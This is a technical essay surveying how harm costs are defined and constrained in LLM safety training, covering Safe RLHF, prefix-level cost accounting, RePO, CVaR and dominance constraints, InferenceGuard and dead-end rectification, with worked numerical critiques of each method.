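Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, argue that this way of training has a structural flaw. When annotators compare two harmless responses, the model has to give one of them a higher cost, and enough of these comparisons could push the cost of a response labelled safe above zero. They note that k responses to a prompt produce k(k − 1)/2 comparisons but only k labels. Dai and colleagues collected three to six responses per prompt, so a prompt with six labels could have up to 15 comparisons.

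Their example has two kinds of safe response. The safer kind has a fixed score C₁ = −0.9, and annotators always rank the other kind, with score C₂, as more harmful. With N comparisons pushing C₂ up and K labels pushing it down, the loss is smallest where

K σ(C₂) = N σ(C₁ − C₂).

Five responses give K = 5 and N = 10, and the solution is C₂ ≈ 0.1. The response is labelled safe but scored unsafe.

The argument is weaker than it looks because it holds C₁ fixed, while real training can lower both scores. If C₁ falls to −5, the same equation gives C₂ ≈ −2.1, which is comfortably safe. The example also counts each label once per response. In the loss that Dai and colleagues published, each pair includes its own labels, so a response's label is counted once for every comparison it appears in. The two forces on C₂ then have equal weight, and the equation becomes σ(C₂) = σ(C₁ − C₂), which gives C₂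 = C₁/2 = −0.45 however many comparisons there are. A second example in Pandit and colleagues' appendix, meant to show that the loss penalises a correct ordering, puts the safe response in the formula's position for the more harmful one.

Their experiments are more persuasive. They trained a cost model, CS-RLHF, on 2,500 prompt–response pairs with absolute labels alone. They then used it and the Safe RLHF cost model to judge answers to 1,000 prompts, and human reviewers checked the results. They also used XSTest, 450 prompts that test whether a system can tell harmless requests containing alarming words from harmful ones.

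| Answers written by | Cost model | Marked safe | Confirmed safe by reviewers | XSTest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Safe RLHF | 94 | 86 | 0.07 |
| Safe RLHF | CS-RLHF | 786 | 714 | 0.91 |
| CS-RLHF | Safe RLHF | 230 | 217 | 0.32 |
| CS-RLHF | CS-RLHF | 898 | 842 | 0.96 |

When either model marked an answer safe, it was right more than 90% of the time. The models differed in how many safe answers they missed. Reviewers confirmed at least 714 safe answers from the Safe RLHF model, and its cost model marked only 86 of them safe, or 12% at most.

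The Safe RLHF cost model was far too strict on these prompts, but it isn't clear that ranking was the cause. A badly placed threshold would produce the same pattern, and moving it might recover many of the missed answers. Pandit and colleagues also found that the model reacted to particular words, giving an unsafe score of 0.70 to a refusal that called social engineering "dangerous and unethical". Their own model had a different base network, and its training data included safe texts with sensitive words, so the comparison changes several things at once.

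Dai and colleagues report contrary evidence. When they used a safety classifier's raw output as the cost during training, the language model's harmlessness improved much less than with their combined cost model. This is possibly because a classifier can give two clearly harmful responses almost the same score, which gives little information for learning which is less harmful. The result suggests keeping both kinds of data and checking the zero point against new labels from the domain where the model will be used.

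### Charging for every prefix

Dai and colleagues assign no cost until the last token, which receives the score of the whole response. Developers who want to catch harm earlier can assign costs to unfinished text instead. Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) do this in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, where the costs of partial answers add up against a budget of 10.

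Adding up costs at each step makes sense in robotics because each collision is a new event. But if a language model writes a borderline sentence and the cost model scores it 0.3, the next prefix still contains that sentence and will probably also score about 0.3. At that rate, ten more harmless tokens add 3.0 to the total, and the 34th charge exceeds a budget of 10.

The table compares this sum with scoring the finished text once and with keeping the score of the worst prefix. It assumes that harmless tokens leave the score unchanged and that a retraction lowers the score only once the retraction is complete.

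| Text | Finished text | Sum over prefixes | Worst prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borderline sentence (0.3), then stop | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Borderline sentence, then ten harmless tokens | 0.3 | 3.3 | 0.3 |
| Serious insult (2.0), then stop | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Serious insult, then a ten-token retraction | 0.2 | 20.2 | 2.0 |

Under the sum, a borderline sentence with a harmless continuation gets a higher penalty than a serious insult, and an insult followed by a retraction gets ten times the penalty of the insult alone. Training or filtering a model this way therefore favors answers that stop early. In Ji and colleagues' experiments, one baseline method kept most of its answers very short to stay within the budget.

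Allowing negative scores doesn't solve the problem. Safe text has a negative cost in Dai and colleagues' scheme, so twenty tokens of pleasantries at −0.5 each would total −10 and cancel out five prefixes at 2.0 each.

A better per-step cost is the change in score, C(new prefix) − C(old prefix). When these changes are added up, the intermediate scores cancel, leaving the score of the finished text minus the score of the prompt. Length by itself then has no effect on the total, and a monitor can still identify which token raised the score.

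Whatever the rule, someone has to decide whether a prefix score means the harm done if the text stopped there or the harm expected from the finished text. In the two-sentence example, a hostile opening scores 1 under the first definition and 0.9 under the second, which allows for a later retraction. A cost model trained only on complete responses is not guaranteed to measure either, because half a sentence is unlike anything in its training data.

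### Later words can change what earlier ones did

That example counted only a hostile second sentence as harm, which gave an expected cost of 0.22. If a developer instead charges 1 at the first hostile sentence and nothing after that, the expected cost is 0.18 + 0.02 + 0.04 = 0.24, because retracted insults now count. Charging 1 for every hostile sentence gives 2 × 0.18 + 0.02 + 0.04 = 0.42. The model's behaviour is identical in all three cases, but it would meet a limit of 0.3 under the first two definitions and exceed it under the third.

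Sometimes a penalty applied before the sentence ends is wrong. "Vaccines cause autism" is false and potentially harmful on its own, but it also begins the sentence "Vaccines cause autism is a claim that large studies have refuted." The full sentence doesn't retract the claim, because it never asserts it. A passage can also look innocent until its final words make it a threat.

The cost can record a repair only if it can fall. Charging for changes allows this, since the insult in the table adds 2.0 and the retraction subtracts 1.8. But many safety methods require every cost to be zero or more. Ji and colleagues make this assumption so that the accumulated cost "cannot decrease". It makes proofs easier, because a text that has exceeded its budget can never come back within it. But it also means the retraction either leaves the charge at 2.0 or increases it, so the method treats a corrected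 mistake as at least as bad as an uncorrected one.

This is reasonable for some harms. Once someone has read a stolen password, an apology doesn't make it secret again, whereas a wrong drug dose corrected in the next sentence may do no harm. The right measure also depends on when the reader sees the text. If software holds back a reply until it is complete, it makes sense to score the finished text. If the words appear as the model writes them, the reader sees an insult even if the model later retracts it, so the score of the worst prefix may be a better measure. That measure never falls either, but it doesn't grow with length.

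### Harm that no single text contains

The harm a text does also depends on who reads it. A cost model that receives only a prompt and a response can at best return an average over the people who might have sent that prompt. Suppose an answer does 100 units of harm when misused and none otherwise. Its expected harm is 0.1 on a service where one reader in a thousand misuses it, and 5 on a service where one in twenty does. A score learned from one population may therefore be badly wrong for another.

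Pandit and colleagues avoid the problem by labelling any response that could assist malicious use as unsafe, whatever the user's stated or presumed intent. This makes labelling more consistent, but it means the nurse and the would-be misuser get the same answer. They acknowledge that their binary labels can't express partial risk or severity that depends on context, and they leave modelling intent to future work.

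The driver-assistance experiment by Pandya and colleagues shows how much the reader can matter. A second language model played the driver, and the adviser had the correct manoeuvre in its prompt and only had to communicate it. With an ordinary simulated driver, 16.6% of runs failed. When the researchers told the driver to follow only advice that seemed particularly urgent, failures rose to 56.7%. The adviser was the same model in both cases, and no one could have predicted the difference from labels on its sentences alone. Real drivers may react differently from simulated ones.

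Several harmless answers can also be harmful in combination. A user might split a dangerous task into ordinary-looking questions. If each answer correctly gets a cost of zero, the total is also zero, and no budget on it will detect the problem. Raising the cost of every piece would catch this user but also penalise everyone who needs one piece for a legitimate reason. A monitor would have to score the answers together, which means including the user's earlier conversations in the state, and it would still miss answers the user got from another company's model.

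### Defining failure by what happens in the world

When a model's output leads to events that someone can measure, developers can define harm by those events and skip the judgement about words. Pandya and colleagues specify failure "in *outcome space*, not text-token space". They use a margin function, which gives the distance to failure and becomes negative once failure has occurred. For a shopping agent with a limit of $50, the margin is

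margin = 50 − total price of the items in the cart.

A cart worth $42 has a margin of 8, and one worth $57 has a margin of −7. The agent's wording doesn't affect the margin, and removing an item restores it, so this definition handles repair easily. For driving, the margin is the distance to the nearest obstacle or road boundary.

Their driving experiments also compare two sources of labels for training a model to choose safe steering actions. When a language model judged from text whether each action would keep the car safe, the trained model reached its goal safely in 44.4% of runs. When the labels came from a controller that knew the car's true position and had learned from simulated outcomes, it did so in 81.9%. This is strong evidence that the labels were the main limit on performance in that task. It doesn't show that text labels are always poor, since judging a steering action from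 a list of angles and distances is very different from recognising an insult. Pandya and colleagues also trained a guardrail directly on outcomes.

Outcome labels require a measurable result that arrives soon enough to use and can be traced to what the model did. Training also has to produce failures without hurting anyone, which usually means using a simulator. Pandya and colleagues list their reliance on simulators with reliable safety signals as a limitation, and say that many agent domains still lack such simulators. Software is one of the easier cases, because a developer can run generated code in an isolated copy of a system and check whether it deletes files. Medical advice is much harder, because the developer rarely learns whether the reader followed it, the effects may take months, and nobody can ethically give patients bad advice to collect labels.

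An outcome label also misses any harm it doesn't measure. A shopping agent could stay under $50 while insulting its user or buying the wrong medicine. Most agents both write and act, so they will need text labels for some harms and outcome labels for others. The resulting costs have no common unit, because a dollar over budget and a point on a cost model's scale measure different things. Unless a developer can justify a conversion rate between them, giving each cost its own limit is safer than adding them together.

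## Bounding the harm: constrained decision processes

A developer who has settled on a cost can set a limit on it. In symbols, a constrained MDP maximises the policy's expected reward,

J_R(π) = E[Σₜ γᵗ rₜ],

while keeping its expected cost within a budget d:

J_C(π) = E[Σₜ γᵗ cₜ] ≤ d.

A constrained decision process can have several costs, each with its own budget. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey of models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements, describes SafeVLA, a training method of this kind that adds up a cost over every step of the robot's task.

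The usual way to solve the problem is to put a price on the cost. The Lagrangian is

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0,

where λ is the price of one unit of cost. Training alternates between two updates. It improves the policy at the current price, then raises the price if the average cost is over budget, or lowers it (never below zero) if the average is under.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, a detailed one with reward 10 and cost 5, and a refusal with reward 2 and cost −5. If the average cost cannot exceed zero, the best policy gives each answer half the time, for an average cost of 0 and an average reward of 6. The corresponding Lagrange multiplier is λ = 0.8, and both answers are worth 6 after subtracting λ times their cost. Constrained MDPs often have randomised solutions like this. Randomising may be fine for a robot that divides its time between a fast route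 and a slow one, but here it gives the harmful answer to half the people who ask.

### Safe RLHF limits an average over whole responses

Dai and colleagues brought this method to language models in 2023. They began with a stricter goal, that every response to every training prompt should have a cost of zero or less. Reinforcement learning offers no straightforward way to guarantee that, so they settled for a limit on the average:

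maximise E[R(x, y)] subject to E[C(x, y)] + d ≤ 0.

Here d is a safety margin, so a larger d makes the limit stricter. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses this kind of expected-cost limit as the standard objective for language models.

Both averages run over prompts x and complete responses y. The constraint doesn't involve tokens, prefixes or transitions, so it describes a contextual bandit with a cost. The token-level process appears only inside the training algorithm, PPO, whose critic may speed up learning but doesn't change what the constraint requires. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) solves the expected-cost problem when choosing among whole responses, but its token-level version is only a heuristic.

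Safe RLHF doesn't need the assumptions about dynamics that make constrained MDPs difficult in robotics. It also can't identify where in a response the harm occurs.

Over three rounds of training with this method, the share of responses that annotators labelled harmful fell from 53.08% for the starting model, Alpaca-7B, to 2.45%. The rounds also added new data and new attack prompts, so we can't attribute the whole fall to the constraint. Dai and colleagues tried seven fixed penalty weights between 0.01 and 100, and none balanced helpfulness and harmlessness as well as the adjustable one.

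They describe d as a control on the probability of harmful responses. This is only loosely true, because costs have no lower bound and very different failure rates can produce the same average cost.

### When safe answers pay for unsafe ones

Peng and colleagues call the problem "safety compensation". In their example, a model answers prompts from two users, with costs of −10 and 5. The second answer is unsafe, but the extremely cautious first answer brings the average down to −2.5, so the constraint holds.

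They tested whether this happens in training by starting from a model whose average cost was already below the threshold, although nearly half its responses were unsafe. Training with the average constraint did not make the model any safer. This is expected, because the Lagrange multiplier on cost falls towards zero once the average is below the threshold, leaving only helpfulness to optimise. Training with their own method, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), reduced the number of unsafe responses.

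RePO charges only for costs above zero. Writing C⁺ for max(C, 0), it maximises

E[R(x, y) − λ C⁺(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

In the example, the average of C⁺ is (0 + 5)/2 = 2.5, and making the safe answer safer still would not reduce it.

The result from the earlier section on states and transitions shows how differently the two penalties act. At a fixed price, the optimal policies are

average constraint: π ∝ π_ref exp((R − λC)/β)

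rectified penalty: π ∝ π_ref exp((R − λC⁺)/β).

With λ = β, the average constraint and the rectified penalty both multiply the weight of a response with cost 5 by e⁻⁵, or about 0.007. But the average constraint also multiplies the weight of a response with cost −10 by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, while the rectified penalty leaves that weight unchanged. Training on the average constraint therefore strongly pushes a model to become ever more cautious where it is already safe.

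In practice, RePO splits each training batch by the sign of the cost. It trains for helpfulness alone on safe responses and for a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness on unsafe ones. Its λ never decreases, although Peng and colleagues cap it to keep training stable. They avoid the ordinary Lagrangian method because its usual justification requires some policy to satisfy the constraint strictly, with an average C⁺ below zero, and no policy can do that.

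The table shows their main results. The cost-model columns use one set of test prompts, and GPT-4 judged responses to a mostly different set.

| Starting model | Training | Average cost | Cost zero or less | Safe according to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 43.99% | 23.74% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% |
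| Llama3.2-3B | Fine-tuning only | 7.51 | 41.59% | 21.98% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.74% | 45.91% |
| Llama3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.46% | 68.60% |

The Safe RLHF version of Llama had an average cost almost seven points below its limit, yet nearly a quarter of its responses had costs above zero. RePO did better on every measure here, and its reward scores were slightly higher than the starting models'. But 4% to 9% of its responses still had costs above zero, as scored by a cost model from the same family as the one used to train it.

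Pandit and colleagues also use a rectified penalty, but they apply it to the average:

J_R(π) − λ max(J_C(π) − d, 0).

This looks almost the same as RePO but behaves quite differently. For the costs −10 and 5 with a limit of zero, the average cost is −2.5 and the penalty is max(−2.5, 0) = 0, so the low cost can still offset the high one. In the example with two possible answers, any fixed λ above 0.8 again leads to a coin flip. They state that their objective enforces safety in expectation, not for each sample, and argue that limiting the worst response would make optimisation brittle.

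They prove that if rewards lie between −R_max and R_max, a fixed λ of at least R_max/ε keeps the optimal policy's average cost within ε of the limit. (If rewards can be negative, the argument seems to need 2R_max/ε, since two policies' average rewards can differ by 2R_max.) Their costs lie between 0 and 1, which restricts compensation. If the average is at most 0.1, no more than 20% of responses can score 0.5 or higher, because a larger share would push the average above 0.1 even if every other response scored 0. A developer who must use an average should therefore prefer a cost that can't go below zero.

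### What the stronger constraints guarantee

Several methods replace the plain average with a stricter measure. To compare them, suppose that 95% of a model's responses have a harm score of −3, 4% have a score of 2, and 1% have a score of 50. For the older model it would replace, 90% of responses have a score of −3 and the other 10% have a score of 2.

| Constraint | Value for the new model | Met? | What follows if it holds |
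|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost at most 0 | −2.27 | Yes | Nothing about any particular response |
| 90% upper confidence bound on the average at most 0 | −1.58, from 100 representative samples | Yes | The average is probably within the limit |
| Average of the worst 5% at most 0 | 11.6 | No | Fewer than 5% of responses are above 0 |
| Stochastic dominance over the old model | Worst 1% costs 50, up from 2 | No | No cost level is exceeded more often than before |
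| Every response at most 0 | 5% are above 0 | No | No response is above 0 |

**Confidence in the average.** Even a model that meets the average limit on its training prompts may miss it on new ones. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* deals with this by setting some prompts aside. Training aims at a deliberately pessimistic version of the limit, and the finished model then answers the held-out prompts. From the m resulting costs, the method computes the upper bound

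U = mean + t × (standard deviation)/√m,

where t comes from Student's t-distribution and depends on m and the permitted error rate δ. It releases the model only if U is within the limit and otherwise returns "No Solution Found".

The guarantee is that a model whose average cost is too high will pass the test at most a fraction δ of the time. It assumes that sample averages follow a normal distribution and that users send the same mix of prompts as the test set. Rare responses with very high costs can make the first assumption false. If the responses that occur 1% of the time in the example had a cost of 500 instead of 50, the true average would be 2.23, but a test of 100 prompts would include none of them 37% of the time, and the model would then almost certainly pass. Testing more prompts makes this less likely, and one of the experiments used 4,000.

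In 30 trials with δ = 0.1, the method never returned a model that exceeded the limit. This result is consistent with the guarantee, but 30 trials are barely enough to test it, because a method with a true failure rate of 9% would also have no failures about 6% of the time. A developer who gets "No Solution Found" has to use fresh prompts for the next attempt, since repeated tests on the same prompts make a model that exceeds the limit more likely to pass.

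**Limits on the tail.** Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average over the worst fraction α of outcomes. For costs, one can write it as

CVaR_α(C) = min over η of {η + E[(C − η)⁺]/α},

where the best η is the cost at which the worst fraction begins. In the example with α = 0.05, the worst responses are the four in a hundred that cost 2 and the one that costs 50, so CVaR is (4 × 2 + 50)/5 = 11.6. A limit on CVaR also limits the failure rate, because the worst 5% can't average zero or less if all of them are above zero.

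Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, train a single model that takes α as an input, so that a medical service and a creative-writing tool could use it at different settings. They maximise the average reward of each prompt's worst responses, averaged over prompts, without setting any limit. This partly protects each prompt's tail, but a good tail on one prompt can still offset a bad tail on another. Estimating the tail average also takes many responses when α is small. With 100 responses to a prompt and α = 0.01, the estimate depends on a single response.

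**Comparison with an existing model.** A new model's costs are stochastically smaller than an old model's if, for every threshold, the new model exceeds it no more often. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, base a training method called RAD on this idea. They sort each model's costs from lowest to highest and compare them at equal ranks, or quantiles. If Q(q) is the cost at quantile q, the new model should satisfy

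Q_new(q) ≤ Q_old(q) for every q between 0 and 1.

This is hard to optimise directly, so RAD instead requires the total improvement to reach some amount κ:

∫ (Q_old(q) − Q_new(q))⁺ dq ≥ κ.

The substitute counts improvements and ignores deteriorations. Suppose all the old model's responses cost 0, while half the new model's cost −30 and half cost 5. The integral is 15, which exceeds the κ of 10 used in the experiments, even though half the responses have become unsafe. Very safe responses can therefore offset unsafe ones again. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't by itself guarantee dominance, but report that the ignored part typically approaches zero by the end of training.

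RAD can also give different quantiles different weights. With equal weights, 92% of responses were safe according to the cost model, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF and 55% for the model both started from. With all the weight on the upper tail, as in CVaR, 97% were safe, although this version's average cost was higher than Safe RLHF's. Most of the benefit seems to come from weighting the tail rather than from dominance itself.

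Dominance also means only that the result is no worse than the reference model, which is a weak guarantee when that model gives unsafe answers 45% of the time.

Dai and colleagues started with the goal that no response should have a positive cost, and Peng and colleagues tried to recover it. An untruncated softmax policy can't meet this goal if any possible response to a prompt has a positive cost, because it gives every response a positive probability. RePO's penalty makes such responses rarer, but ruling them out requires a truncated sampler or a check on the finished text.

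### InferenceGuard: carrying the budget along with the text

Ji and colleagues aim to limit the harm in every response without retraining the model. Their method, InferenceGuard, steers the model as it writes, and they prove a theorem under which responses stay within the limit "almost surely", meaning with probability one. Unlike Safe RLHF, InferenceGuard relies on a step-by-step process, because it scores every prefix for harm and keeps a running total.

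The account is a number z that starts at the budget, z₀ = d. After each token, InferenceGuard subtracts the new cost and divides by the discount factor:

zₜ₊₁ = (zₜ − cₜ)/γ.

With γ = 1 and d = 10, costs of 3, 4, 2 and 2 would take z from 10 to 7, 3, 1 and −1, so the fourth token exhausts the budget. Dividing by γ converts the remaining budget into the units of the next step. The experiments used γ = 0.999, so harm at the 500th token counts for only 61% as much as harm at the start. It's hard to see why a threat should count for less because it comes late in a reply, although discounting is natural for a machine that runs indefinitely.

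Adding z to the state is called state augmentation. It is essential in robotics, because a robot's position doesn't show how many collisions it has already had. For text it is formally redundant, since the full prefix and the cost model are enough to recompute every earlier cost. Including z mainly saves the steering network from computing the total.

With z in the state, the constraint can become part of the objective. InferenceGuard leaves the task cost (the negative of the reward) unchanged while z is above zero and makes it infinite once z reaches zero. Because the method assumes that safety costs are never negative, checking z at the end is equivalent to checking it at every step. The result is an ordinary MDP with no separate constraint and no λ to tune. In practice, the method uses a large number n instead of infinity.

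To look ahead, Ji and colleagues train a critic with about 0.7 billion parameters. It takes the language model's internal activations and z as input, and predicts whether the finished response will be within budget and what its task cost will be. The critic is trained on five responses per prompt sampled from the original model, so it learns to predict what would happen if the model continued without guidance.

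The search then works in blocks of 32 tokens:

1. The language model samples 128 continuations of the current candidates.
2. The critic scores them, and any that it expects to go over budget get the penalty n.
3. If at least one looks safe, the best 32 go on to the next block.
4. If none does, the model tries again with a penalty on the tokens it has just used.
5. If the last round also fails, the search continues with the unsafe candidates.

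### Why the theorem doesn't give 100%

The theorem's proof is short. If a policy had any chance of going over budget, that chance multiplied by an infinite penalty would make its expected cost infinite. So an optimal policy with a finite expected cost never goes over budget.

The theorem assumes that such a policy exists. An untruncated softmax sampler gives every possible response some probability, so it can't meet this assumption unless every possible response is within budget. A policy that always gives the same harmless refusal could meet it. The assumption can therefore be met, but the theorem's guarantee depends on allowing the policy to give some responses zero probability. The theorem also assumes that the internal activations preserve all the relevant costs and transitions, and that some technical continuity conditions hold.

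The table compares guided and unguided models on PKU-SafeRLHF, the dataset that Dai and colleagues' project released. Alpaca-7B has had no safety training, and Beaver-7B-v3 was trained with three rounds of Safe RLHF. A response counts as safe if its accumulated cost is at most 10.

| Model | Alone | InferenceGuard without critic | InferenceGuard with critic | Seconds per response, alone and with critic |
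|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | 29.47% | 88.14% | 91.04% | 1.1 and 71 |
| Beaver-7B-v3 | 75.89% | 99.7% | 100% | 1.2 and 39 |

These are large improvements, and the comparison with simpler methods again shows why averages mislead. One baseline sampled 500 complete Alpaca responses and picked the one with the best Lagrangian score. Its average cost was −1.27, lower than the −1.01 for InferenceGuard with the critic, but only 52.17% of its responses were within budget.

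Still, about 9% of the guided Alpaca responses exceeded a limit that the theorem treats as unbreakable. The theorem is about an exact solution of the reshaped problem, while the experiment ran an approximate search, so the two results are consistent. The search can choose only among the continuations it samples, and InferenceGuard samples from the untruncated distribution. If 99% of the continuations of some prompt would exceed the limit, 128 independent samples would all do so 28% of the time. The critic can also be wrong, particularly because it predicts what the unguided model would do. When every candidate fails, the search still returns an unsafe response, which a policy with an infinite penalty would do only if it had no alternative.

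Beaver is an easier case because most of its responses are already within budget, so 128 samples nearly always include a good one. Its score of 100% is a measured frequency and doesn't confirm the theorem. Even if the test covered all 3,400 prompts in the dataset's test set, a failure rate of up to about 0.09% would still be plausible.

The assumption that costs are never negative is also doubtful here. Ji and colleagues report only negative average costs for InferenceGuard, from −0.63 to −2.96. Unless the software clips negative costs to zero, z can rise as well as fall, which would allow safety compensation within a single response.

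The same cost model guides the search and scores the results, so the 91.04% and 100% figures measure compliance with that model's budget. People might judge the responses differently.

The software doesn't need to show any text until the search has finished, so it could close much of the gap by replacing any over-budget response with a fixed refusal that the developer has already checked. It would have to replace the whole response, because adding an apology can't reduce the accumulated cost. Every output would then be guaranteed to stay within budget, but the system would refuse about 9% of the Alpaca test prompts. This guarantee would need no critic, Bellman equation or assumption about dynamics, though it would still apply only to the cost model's scores.

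### Choosing a constraint

A limit on the average makes sense when harms add up and can offset each other, as with minor annoyances across many conversations, but it is a poor choice for scores that go far below zero.

Developers who mainly care how often a model fails can give each response a cost of 1 if it is unsafe and 0 if it isn't. The average cost is then the failure rate, and very safe responses can't offset unsafe ones. This also makes a held-out test easy to interpret. If 3,000 randomly chosen prompts produce no unsafe response, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate on such prompts is below 0.1%. For most chat systems, this is probably a better starting point than the average of a raw cost score.

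A failure rate counts a rude remark and a recipe for poison equally. When severity varies widely and the scores measure it reasonably well, a limit on CVaR is worth the extra samples. Dominance suits a developer who is replacing a model that users already accept, provided a separate test checks whether any quantile has become worse.

When even one failure is unacceptable, software should enforce the constraint at the output, where it can block or replace a response. Training is still useful because it reduces how often the software has to do so.

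InferenceGuard's accounting fits some agents better than it fits text. For the shopping agent with a $50 limit, z is the money left. Purchases add up, past spending may be missing from a shortened transcript, and the payment software can reject any order that would exceed the balance. The software can therefore enforce the limit on every run, as long as it has the full charge before it pays. If the shop can add delivery fees afterwards, the check must use the highest possible total.

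## Spotting points of no return: dead ends

A limit on harm is easier to keep if one can tell when it is about to become impossible to keep. Dead-end theory tries to identify that moment, though it had to change considerably to be useful for text.

### Dead ends in games and hospitals

In 2019, Fatemi and colleagues studied games in which random exploration almost never succeeds. Suppose a character has to cross a narrow bridge. Most random steps send it over the edge, and the fall may last many more steps before the game registers a loss. The learner keeps choosing actions during the fall, but none of them changes the outcome.

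The patent application *Secure Exploration For Reinforcement Learning* (Van Seijen and Fatemi Booshehri, 2020) formally defines a dead end as a state from which every trajectory reaches an undesired terminal state with probability 1, within a bounded number of steps and with no positive reward on the way. Any state the learner can reach from a dead end before the episode finishes is therefore also a dead end.

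The theory limits risky actions through a "security condition". Let P(s, a) be the probability that action a leads from state s to a dead end, and F(s, a) the probability that it ends the episode badly at once. In the version that Fatemi and colleagues used for medicine in 2021, a policy is secure if, for every λ between 0 and 1,

P(s, a) + F(s, a) ≥ λ implies π(a | s) ≤ 1 − λ.

So if a treatment has an 80% chance of putting the patient in a dead end, doctors should choose it at most 20% of the time.

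Nobody has a list of the dead ends, so nobody can check this condition directly. The solution is to use the sepsis values from the first section, which are minus a probability of death. The optimal value satisfies

−Q*(s, a) = P(s, a) + F(s, a) + M(s, a),

where M is the probability of avoiding both a dead end and immediate death, but dying later despite the best possible treatment. Since M can't be negative, any policy that obeys

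π(a | s) ≤ 1 + Q*(s, a)

is secure. Suppose a treatment leads to a dead end half the time and to immediate death 10% of the time, and otherwise leaves a 25% risk of death that no later treatment could remove. Then M = 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1, Q* = −0.7 and the cap is 0.3. The security condition alone would allow 0.4, so the cap is a little stricter than it needs to be. A state is a dead end exactly when Q* is −1 for every action.

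Fatemi and colleagues applied this to the records of 19,611 intensive-care patients with sepsis, with 25 possible treatments at each step. They trained one network to estimate the risk of death and another to estimate the chance of recovery, and raised a red flag when the risk was high and the chance of recovery was low. Among patients who died, 32.6% stayed under a red flag for more than eight hours, compared with 0.5% of survivors. They also judged that 2.7% of the patients who died had entered a dead end up to 48 hours before death, with a false-positive rate of 0.2%.

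These are estimates, because nobody could go back and try the other treatments. The risk network's threshold for a red flag was −0.25, far from −1, and the recorded "deaths" include cases where staff disconnected life support. But the idea is sound in medicine, because organ damage can be too severe for any available treatment to repair, regardless of what the doctors would usually do next.

### A retraction is nearly always available

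An untruncated sampler can continue any prefix in any way, so text has no counterpart to organ failure. A prefix is a dead end only when the judge of the finished text would reject every continuation that fits within the length limit. For example, a model can apologise for an insult it has written, or stop partway through a dangerous recipe and decline to finish it.

Whether an apology after harmful text changes the verdict depends on the judge. *Safe at One Loop, Risky at Another* (2026) includes the instructions for the classifier in HarmBench, a widely used test of whether models comply with harmful requests. Under those instructions, a text that contains the harmful behaviour counts as harmful even if it also contains caveats or warnings. So once the model has written a complete, working recipe, every continuation will fail the test.

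That is a dead end by definition, but it begins only once the harm is complete. A red flag two days before a patient's death gives doctors some warning for the next patient, and perhaps a chance to question the estimate. Under HarmBench's rules, a developer would learn nothing from a dead-end detector for text that they couldn't learn from an ordinary check of the text so far.

Still, a model may be able to recover from a bad passage but rarely do so. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) conjectures that models don't learn to correct an error immediately because their training text contains few or no examples of this. *Once-More* (Gao, Ng and Wang, 2026) similarly describes early errors that spread through long outputs. Both papers mainly concern reasoning mistakes, but a model that starts writing hostile text could continue for a similar reason. The useful quantity for text is therefore the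 probability that the model will recover, which isn't part of the strict definition.

### Rectification: from certain failure to probable failure

In *Systematic Rectification of Language Models via Dead-end Analysis*, Cao and colleagues (2023) relax the definition. They define a β-dead-end as a state from which an undesired ending follows with probability at least β. Their reason is partly that toxicity is uncertain even in a finished text, because it depends on the writer, the reader and the context. They also count the randomness of the tokens still to come. The security condition becomes

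P_β(s, a) + F_β(s, a) ≥ λ implies π(a | s) ≤ 1 − βλ,

where P_β is the probability that token a leads to a β-dead-end, and F_β the probability that it ends the text in a way that counts as toxic with probability above β.

The first theorem uses a reward of −1 for a toxic ending and 0 otherwise, as in the medical work. Any policy with π(a | s) ≤ 1 + Q*(s, a) then satisfies the relaxed condition for every λ and β.

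The second theorem allows an approximate Q in place of Q*, provided that it meets three requirements. It must be at most −β at every β-dead-end, and it must never be positive. It must also satisfy

Q(s, a) ≤ r + max over a′ of Q(s′, a′),

where s′ is the prefix after adding token a. In other words, the estimate for a token can't be more optimistic than the reward plus the best estimate one token later. Errors elsewhere do no damage to the guarantee as long as they are pessimistic in this sense.

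Cao and colleagues acknowledge that λ can only be 0 or 1 when transitions are deterministic, as they are in text generation, because a token either leads to a β-dead-end or doesn't. The condition then caps a token's probability at 1 − β if the next prefix is a β-dead-end, and otherwise doesn't restrict it. They keep the general form for dialogues and other settings where the next state is uncertain.

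This rule is weaker than it sounds because it limits each token separately. Suppose eleven tokens each have probability 0.09 and lead to 0.9-dead-ends. Each is under its ceiling of 0.1, but the model still enters a 0.9-dead-end 99% of the time. The same thing could happen with 25 treatments, but it is a much bigger problem with a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens.

### Why the optimal value is the wrong one to learn

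The other admission concerns training. Q-learning, the usual way to estimate Q*, moves each estimate towards

r + max over a′ of Q(s′, a′).

All the values lie between −1 and 0, and the training data contain only a tiny fraction of the tokens that could follow s′. Some untried token nearly always has an estimate close to zero, so the maximum is close to zero too. Cao and colleagues call the resulting updates meaningless. They instead use a rule like SARSA, which replaces the maximum with Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the token that came next in the data. This rule learns Q^π, the value of the policy that generated the data.

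More data wouldn't solve this problem, though they present it as one of limited data. At least one of the possible tokens nearly always begins an acceptable ending, so the true optimal value is also close to zero. Even a perfect estimate of Q* would give a cap near 1 almost everywhere and leave the model practically unchanged.

The first theorem also requires β to be a risk that no choice of later tokens could reduce, which is narrower than the paper's definition. If β includes the randomness of sampling, a prefix that the model turns toxic 90% of the time is a 0.9-dead-end, and the token leading to it should have a probability of at most 0.1. But if a safe continuation exists, Q* is 0 and the theorem caps the probability at 1. Using Q^π avoids this problem, because a 90% risk under the model's own sampling gives Q^π = −0.9 and a cap of 0.1.

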